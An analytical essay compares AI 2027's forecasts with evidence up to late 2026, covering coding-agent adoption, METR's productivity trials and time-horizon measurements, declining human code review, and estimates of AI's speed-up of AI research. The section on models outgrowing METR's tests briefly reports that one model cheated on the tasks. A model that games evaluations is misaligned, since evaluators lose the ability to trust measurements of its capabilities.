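Companies' use of agents is harder to judge. According to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), business and university customers got access on 8 August 2025, but that doesn't show how many used it. In the comments on Second Thoughts, a blog that reviewed AI 2027's record in 2026, Lifland argued that the AI companies' rapidly growing revenue was better evidence than anecdotes about businesses struggling to adopt AI. The blogger replied that revenue was very high for such a young technology but low for models as capable as their benchmark scores implied. These observations can both be true, and revenue does show that businesses pay for AI. But it also includes chatbots and coding tools,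 so it doesn't show how many businesses have an agent doing office work.

### How easy were the claims?

| Claim | Situation in April 2025 | What would have refuted it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies advertise agents as personal assistants | Operator was available as a research preview | AI companies giving up on such products |
| Agents ask before buying | Operator already had safety controls | Leading agents that buy without asking |
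| Agents struggle to find users | Operator was still a preview | A clear mass-market success |
| Agents are unreliable | Operator scored 38% on OSWorld | Near-perfect results on everyday tasks |
| The best performance costs hundreds of dollars a month | OpenAI's Pro plan cost $200 and Devin cost $500 | The best agents on a $20 plan without tight limits |
| Many companies find uses for agents | Glean and others sold AI tools to businesses | Almost no use by businesses |

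The claim about use was probably the riskiest. OpenAI added its agent to a menu in ChatGPT, which already had a huge audience, so a good enough agent could have spread within weeks. The price claim came closest to failing. The "many companies" claim could hardly have failed, because a few thousand firms would make it true.

A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* recalled that few people had found the scenario's predictions for 2025 radical, and doubted that even a hardcore skeptic would have been much further off. On these six claims, someone who predicted in April 2025 that assistants would not improve at all by the summer would have done just as well as AI 2027, except on the OSWorld forecast. By early August, the best OSWorld score had risen most of the way to the level that Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted.

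## Coding agents that work like employees

AI 2027 expected more of coding agents than of personal assistants. It predicted that in 2025 AIs would "function more like employees", taking instructions through Slack or Teams and sometimes saving hours or days of work. It also predicted that in early 2026 an AI called Agent-1 would be like a scatterbrained employee who needs careful management. The first prediction was mostly right by the end of 2025. The second was right for early 2026 but too cautious for the rest of the year, at least at Anthropic. Developers now produce far more code than before, but the amount of finished software has grown much less.

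### From autocomplete to thousands of agents

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete, such as GitHub Copilot at its launch, suggests code as the programmer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code running on the programmer's own computer, write and edit code alongside the programmer. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex running remotely, work on an assigned task without supervision. They can deliver a whole pull request, a set of changes that other people review before merging it into the project.

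The "employee" in AI 2027 is an autonomous agent. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected coding agents to become more like Devin, which was already on sale. This was a fairly safe prediction, since Anthropic had released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out. The prediction that people would use agents through chat programs such as Slack or Teams was mostly wrong. The AI Futures Project conceded that few people worked this way, but considered the prediction right in spirit because agents were working more independently. That seems fair, because how much of the job programmers hand over matters much more than which program they use to do it.

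By 2026 programmers could hand a lot of work over to agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic would normally expect it to take two to three days. Agents at Anthropic also pass hours of work on to other agents. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that the company had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August 2026.

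Claude Code's revenue is good evidence of how widely coding agents have been adopted, because it excludes ordinary chatbots. By early September 2025, its annualized revenue had passed $500 million and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that annualized revenue was over $2.5 billion by early February 2026, a fivefold increase in five months.

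Programmers who publish their work also took up coding agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of the agents in 129,134 GitHub projects and estimated that 16–23% had adopted them in 2025. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Its Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Programmers evidently want coding agents, but these figures don't measure how much time the agents save.

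### METR's trials

METR's first trial suggested that AI tools were slowing programmers down. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it was saving them roughly 20% of their time.

METR (2026) then ran a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part.

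| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The last column converts time into speed. For example, someone who needs 18% less time works 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as fast. Both later confidence intervals include zero, so the second trial alone can't rule out that AI made no difference.

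METR thinks that the later estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

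One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore could not capture these time savings, which are the kind AI 2027 described.

The first trial doesn't refute the prediction for 2025 either. AI 2027 said agents would "sometimes" save hours or days, and a tool can do that even if it slows its users down on average. But the trial does make the comparison with employees look premature for the first half of the year. The comparison was reasonable by the end of the year: METR believes developers were probably faster with AI by then, and many were unwilling to work without it. The AI Futures Project thought coding agents might even have been slightly more reliable in 2025 than it had expected. The prediction for 2025 was right overall, though it was perhaps a few months early and was wrong about the chat programs.

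### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on a whole company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

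The company met the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.1 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of this increase, because other things at the company changed too. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46.

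Even that number is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. He and his colleagues argue that these methods miss gains that grow as people use AI more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing. But productive developers may simply use AI more, so a typical developer should not expect to triple their output by using it heavily.

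Developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They also added more new features and bug fixes, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This difference might help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, in which experienced developers worked on projects they knew well. But in METR's second trial, the new recruits gained less than the original developers, even though some of them worked on smaller and younger projects.

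The company's spending supports AI 2027's claim about prices better than the consumer plans do. The average developer used $42 worth of Claude Code in July 2025 and $856 worth in April 2026. The company put no limit on AI use and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra code turns into software that people can use. They combined public GitHub data with Microsoft's records for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools.

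| Measure of output | Output after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every step because people still have to review changes, combine them and decide when to publish. Demirer and colleagues model each stage of production as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.25, where zero means they are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels, and a high value means either can easily replace the other.

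With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and equal weights on code (C) and human effort (H), the next stage's output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. Better coding agents will therefore have little effect on releases unless they also take over some of the later work.

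The effect is even weaker in the app stores. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more mildly in Google's store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of these stores. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

These results cover mostly public projects and leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which may be where agents help most. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so some of the increase could reflect new projects they were about to start anyway. Still, neither problem easily explains why lines of code grew so much more than releases.

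Programmers' estimates show a similar difference between speed and results. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked. For example, someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not be worth much. METR's staff, who knew how badly people had judged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

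### Who checks the code?

"Careful management" could mean breaking work into small tasks for the agent or checking its output. The studies of code review show that people are checking a smaller share of that output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

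Code quality didn't visibly decline. Developers reversed merged changes about as often as before and didn't have to fix them more often afterward. But these measures are crude, and problems such as code that nobody understands could take years to appear.

In open-source AI projects, human review has declined mostly among the heaviest users of agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people caused it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. These developers were already unusual in early 2024, before such agents existed, when their rate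 was only about 50%.

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to find more to discuss. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

Anthropic has also automated part of its checking by having Claude read every proposed change before it can enter the company's code. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused failures of its website. The company says human review has become a bottleneck.

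### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site.

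Part of this last increase may come from a different way of counting. The 80% is Claude's share of the lines of code merged into Anthropic's products and systems. It is a cautious figure because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and the remaining 20% includes code that other programs generated automatically. The company's leaders had already put Claude's share at 90% or more by then, but they included scripts and experimental code.

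A high share of AI-written code shows that engineers have stopped writing most code by hand and consider the agents' code good enough to use, but it is almost no evidence that they work faster. A programmer who used to write ten functions a week, and now writes one while an agent writes the other nine, has reached 90% without producing more. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by April 2026, yet output per developer had only doubled, and the study's main estimate was that AI had raised output per developer by about 50%.

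The amount of code is no better as a measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. According to the filing, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level one quarter later. The engineers are unlikely to have become more than five times as productive in three months. If the second figure is an average, a few people with very many agents could account for much of the jump.

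### Is the scatterbrained employee still a good description?

AI 2027's description of Agent-1 fit real coding agents well in early 2026. Agent-1 was strongest on well-defined coding problems, and Anthropic's records of its staff's Claude Code sessions show that Claude had a similar limit at first. In late 2025, Claude succeeded without needing correction only about a quarter of the time on the most open-ended problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like.

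By May 2026, Claude's success rate on these problems was 76%. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and Anthropic has an interest in making its product look good. The rise is more believable because METR also found that the length of tasks models can complete increased quickly. In AI 2027, the main new release in the rest of 2026 is a cheaper version of Agent-1, so the scenario implied less progress in ordinary coding work after the spring than occurred.

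Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead also wrote in April 2026 that agentic coding had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Their expectations had become more cautious during 2025, so this doesn't mean that agents were ahead of AI 2027's predictions.

The scenario was still right that agents would need managers. In August 2026 Claude did large parts of about 90% of Anthropic's research and development work, but it led only 26%, where leading means it could do most of a task from a general instruction. People supervised it even when it led. They also still choose most of the goals, and Anthropic reports that Claude remains much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out the work. Outside coding the old description fits better, as Epoch AI's tests of office work showed.

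## The length of coding tasks AI can finish

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, is the most direct check on AI 2027's forecast of when AI could take over coding. At the end of 2025, progress matched the timelines model behind AI 2027 but was well behind an erroneous graph that the scenario's authors had published. In 2026 the time horizon kept doubling about every four months. That is fast, but the timelines model predicted much faster growth, and its figure for the end of 2026 now looks out of reach.

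### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled people, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do them as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

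Each model then makes six attempts at every task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and staff look for runs in which it cheated. Models fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

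*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, whose curve crosses 50% success at 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% at 25 minutes. These two points give a slope k of about 0.8, so the curve predicts success on roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

The time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works, since models usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of solving a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours on every attempt, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

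### Why the doubling time matters so much

METR first reported in March 2025 that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though the doubling time since 2024 looked closer to four months. AI 2027's timelines model assigned roughly 40% probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and about the same probability to a constant doubling time.

The model started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. The table extends that figure in three ways, with a 40-hour work week and a 2,000-hour work year.

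| Time since the start | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling takes 4 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 49 minutes | 2 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 24 months | 2.7 hours | 16 hours | 104 hours (2.6 work weeks) |
| 36 months | 8.8 hours | 128 hours (3.2 work weeks) | About 470 work years |

After two years, the four-month trend is six times as high as the seven-month trend. The accelerating curve is barely above the four-month trend after one year, but then rises much faster than both. Its doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on, so infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value.

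AI 2027 argued that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it, so the curve has to shoot up at some point. It also argued that going from one-week to two-week tasks might require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks. These are reasonable arguments that growth will accelerate eventually, but they don't show that it had started to accelerate by 2025 or that 10% is the right number.

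### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model after going through its code. The main objection was to the accelerating curve, because infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential and METR's data was not enough to choose among them. titotal drew two that fitted the data closely. By 2030, the task length became infinite on one and reached only a few months on the other.

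titotal also objected to the parameters. Every simulation started at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own estimates had wide error bars. The model took its doubling time from recent data, which would be a mistake if the recent speed-up was temporary. A separate step, which lets AI speed up AI research along the way, then brought the forecast much closer.

The two main forecasters also disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months, and Lifland chose 10 years to allow for the gap between METR's tasks and real work. Lifland's figure is 80 times Jurkovic's, or 6.3 more doublings. At four months per doubling, this difference alone moves the date by more than two years.

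Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He accepted some of the points and promised several changes to the write-up, but disagreed with titotal on method. A revised model from the same month addressed some of the objections, though titotal thought most still stood.

The criticism also applies to the AI Futures Project's newer model, from December 2025. When one reader set it so that doublings don't get easier, its predicted date for automated coding moved to 2042. The required time horizon is also still a matter of judgment. In April 2026, Kokotajlo reported with colleagues that he had cut his requirement from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

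titotal was right that the model mostly turns its authors' assumptions into dates. Anyone who doubted that growth would accelerate had little reason to change their mind after seeing the simulations. But this doesn't make the assumption false, and only later measurements could test it.

### The graph with the wrong curve

Most readers saw only a graph of 80% time horizons, not the simulations. The graph had an accelerating line that reached about four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes in August, a reader replying to tdo called this strong evidence against the accelerating model. Reaching four hours by December would have required an AI model with a time horizon almost ten times as long, and none appeared.

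However, the line on the graph mistakenly rose faster than the model it was supposed to illustrate, an error the AI Futures Project acknowledged when it graded its 2025 predictions. The 80% time horizon had progressed at 0.66 times the pace of the published line but, after an adjustment for a later change in METR's tasks, at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central trajectory for a superhuman coder in March 2027. The AI Futures Project thinks the ratio would have been somewhere in between if it had used its newer model to make the predictions in April 2025.

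The 0.66 is the fair grade for what the authors told the public, since few people could have known that the line was too high. The 1.04 is better for judging whether events were still compatible with the scenario's dates. However, it only weakly supports the accelerating curve, because in the first year that curve is very close to one with a constant four-month doubling time.

### From one hour to a work week

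METR replaced its set of tasks in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that the set grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and that the number taking people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table gives the 50% time horizons on both versions of the set. The intervals are for the newer figure where there is one.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% confidence interval |
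|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | 0.5–1.8 h |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1.2–3.4 h |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | 1.0–2.8 h |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 2–8 h |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 53 min | – | 1.4–6.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2.8–12 h |
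| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 h | 5.3–66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | At least 16 h | 8.5–55 h |

The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the Mythos Preview figure comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The 80% time horizon started much lower than the 50% time horizon and grew more slowly. It was 15 minutes in early 2025, 20 minutes for o3 and Claude Opus 4, and 25 minutes for GPT-5. By early 2026 the best model had reached 1 hour 10 minutes. The 80% time horizon therefore doubled a little over two times in about a year, while the 50% time horizon doubled three and a half times. The new tasks may explain part of the difference, but METR had previously found very similar trends at the two success rates. AI 2027's forecast uses the 80% time horizon, so the better-known 50% chart makes progress toward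 the forecast look faster than it was.

The new tasks also raised the measured rate of growth, because METR's estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones. Since 2023, the 50% time horizon had doubled every 165 days on the original tasks, but every 131 days on the new ones. For growth since 2024, the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 109 days to 89.

In November 2026 METR published another update, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a secondhand account, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

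This is still not enough to tell whether growth is accelerating. Going from one hour to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings. That would take 21 months at a constant four months per doubling and 17 months on the accelerating curve. At 3.6 months per doubling, it takes 19 months, halfway between the two. The next 5.3 doublings will be a much better test, because they would take about 10 months on the accelerating curve, compared with another 21 at the constant rate.

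### Three work weeks by the end of 2026

In the original model's central trajectory, the 80% time horizon reaches about three work weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. Actual progress matched that trajectory at the end of 2025, when the time horizon was about an hour. Staying on it through 2026 required about seven doublings, one every seven or eight weeks, which is far faster than any rate METR has measured.

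How far short models will fall depends on their current 80% time horizon, which is uncertain. If the work week in METR's update is a 50% time horizon, like its headline figures, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% time horizons is the same as for GPT-5, the 80% time horizon is about seven hours. It would then have to double four more times to reach the target, which would happen around the beginning of 2028.

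*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a critique of such forecasts, gives a more generous estimate. It uses Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks instead of METR's tasks, and puts the best models' 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. From there, the horizon would reach three work weeks in about April 2027. But 26.7 hours is probably too high, because it would mean more than four doublings since early 2026, much faster than METR's trend.

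The gap is much larger under the newer model. Its authors built one trajectory by hand to match AI 2027's dates, and that trajectory reaches a time horizon of about a work year by the end of 2026, 17 times the three work weeks in their older model. AI progress is therefore a few doublings behind AI 2027 under the older model and about eight under the newer one.

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5, a strong model it tested in June, is also consistent with AI 2027's prediction being wrong. METR (2026) thought the model was roughly on trend but probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" for frontier projects lasting several weeks.

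### Models have outgrown the test

To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 few were left. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and the times for the rest are estimates. A few results can therefore change a model's measured limit a lot, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 hours to 66. Understanding AI reported that METR's staff have warned people not to take the latest results too literally.

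Small choices in the analysis also matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in fitting the curve. Correcting it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Later, METR could not give figures for some models. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper limit on the length of tasks the model could finish. It also published no reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tasks.

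The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, whereas the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort the doubling time too.

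Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 50% time horizon rose through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of early 2025, so some of its rapid growth in those years may be an artifact of measuring ability by task length. This can't explain the growth since then, because the 50% time horizon was already above 30 minutes.

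### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score the results. METR bases each task's length on how long it takes people who are new to the work, like a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project would often be faster, so an eight-hour time horizon represents less than a day of an experienced employee's work. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

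The November update tested this directly by adding tasks that depend on judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

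Naam's critique relies on AI companies' data about how AI performs on their employees' actual work, taken from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a Google report on Gemini 4 Argon. By Naam's calculation, the reconstructed 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models on both kinds of work, the gap was still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

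These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Some of the jobs that employees give to AI are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If these make up more than a fifth of the total, no model can reach 80% success at any length. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, is far ahead of the other two.

Even a much smaller gap would matter for AI 2027, because its superhuman coder must handle messy, open-ended research engineering as well as automatically scored tasks. Lifland's requirement of 10 years allowed for a large gap, while Jurkovic's 1.5 months allowed for a small one. The company data support the larger allowance. On that basis, the superhuman coder would arrive well after March 2027 unless growth in task length accelerates sharply.

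## How much AI speeds up AI research

In AI 2027, the takeoff happens because AI speeds up AI research. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project found that this speed-up was growing at only 17% of the scenario's pace. In November, after METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the project concluded that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Both figures probably overstate the gap between the scenario and what happened. In spring 2026, AI seems to have helped Anthropic's research about as much as predicted, or somewhat less. By autumn, it was probably helping somewhat more than predicted, but most of the evidence for autumn is secret, and the margin of error is wide enough that the speed-up may still have been behind the scenario.

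### The scenario's multipliers

OpenBrain's AI research progress multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 1.9 at the end of the year. It applies only to the half of AI progress that comes from better algorithms. If algorithms improve m times as fast as they would without AI, overall progress is therefore about (1 + m)/2 times as fast.

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier on algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
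|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| End of 2026 | 1.9 | 1.45 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 |

Estimates of the real speed-up are easy to confuse because some are for coding, some for all of a researcher's work, some for algorithms and some for overall progress. Doubling the speed of overall progress would match the scenario's level for January 2027, but doubling only the speed of coding would fall well short of even its level for early 2026.

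### Why research speeds up less than coding

Researchers test ideas by training models, and writing the code faster doesn't reduce the computing time an experiment needs. For example, testing an idea might take ten days: four to write the code, three to plan the experiment and interpret the results, and three to run it. If AI made the coding four times as fast, the process would still take seven days, so research would go only about 1.4 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

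Researchers can partly get around this limit by choosing their experiments more carefully or preparing the next one while they wait. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit:

speed of research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is how many times faster the researchers work, and C is the factor by which computing power grows. If computing power didn't grow, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research.

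AI also speeds up researchers' overall work by less than it speeds up their coding. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that coding and their other work combine in a similar way. If AI quadruples their code output and helps with nothing else, they get twice as much done. By Greenblatt's formula, research then goes about 1.5 times as fast. AI 2027's prediction for early 2026 therefore required a coding uplift of roughly 4.

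### Why the February grade was so low

The 17% mainly reflects a lower starting point, because the AI Futures Project had reduced its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for the start of the scenario, so measured from the old estimate, the speedup had barely increased in nine months.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the scenario starts at 1.15 and reaches 1.35 by the end of the year. The forecasters later decide that the real values were 1.05 at the start and 1.18 at the end. AI's contribution has grown by 0.13, or 65% of the predicted 0.20. But the final value is only 0.03 above the scenario's starting value, which gives a pace of 15%.

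The low grade correctly showed that AI was helping less than the scenario had assumed, but it was a poor indicator of how quickly that help was growing. Anyone who extended the 17% into 2026 would have expected very little change.

The estimates were also weak because, as one reader of the grading noted, almost all the data came from people's opinions of their own productivity. Anthropic's staff reported gains of 30% to 700% with Claude Opus 4.6.

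### Surveys and estimates in spring 2026

In surveys of Anthropic's employees, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 over the seven months ending in spring 2026. The part due to AI (uplift minus one) grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

Outsiders doubted the 4x figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the figure covered all work, Anthropic would be as happy to keep using AI as to give it up and have each technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. METR (2026) had similar doubts about the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticized the sample size and question wording, and pointed out that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work, as its own first trial had shown.

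Kwa estimated the speedup from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merged, rather than from opinions. If coding is half the job, this rise implies that researchers get √8, or about 2.8, times as much done.

The result hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would normally shift their time away from coding, so an eightfold increase in code means AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. That would free a lot of time for other work, and the overall gain would be a factor of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, so each hour would need to be only about four times as productive, and the overall gain would be a factor of 3.1.

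The quality of the extra code matters much more. AI tends to write longer code for the same purpose. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI added roughly 1.8 times as many lines, although the estimate is very uncertain. Researchers also ask AI for things they would never have bothered to write, such as a diagram of every task in a project. Kwa estimated a gain of about 2.5 but noted that some colleagues at METR disagreed.

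The table converts the main estimates into the scenario's multiplier using Greenblatt's formula and, for coding, Kwa's assumption that coding is half the job.

| Estimate | Researchers' speed | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Staff survey, if the 4 is for coding | 2 | 1.5 |
| Staff survey, if the 4 is for all work | 4 | 2.1 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Kwa's estimate if AI code is 1.8 times as long | 1.8–2.1 | 1.4–1.5 |
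| Greenblatt's estimate for all research labor | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Kokotajlo's estimate of coding uplift in August, 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

AI 2027's multiplier for early 2026 is in the middle of this range. The lower estimates are more believable than the survey, because employees have often overestimated their gains. But all the estimates would be compatible with a delay of months, not years, which is a much smaller error than the 17% suggested.

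### How the work changed by autumn

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This is hard to convert into a speed-up, because research may not go much faster if Claude does about a quarter of the work but people still have to wait for the remaining steps. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Still, the share changed so much in six months that the spring estimates are a poor guide to the autumn.

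OpenAI reported similar changes in September, saying that its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures.

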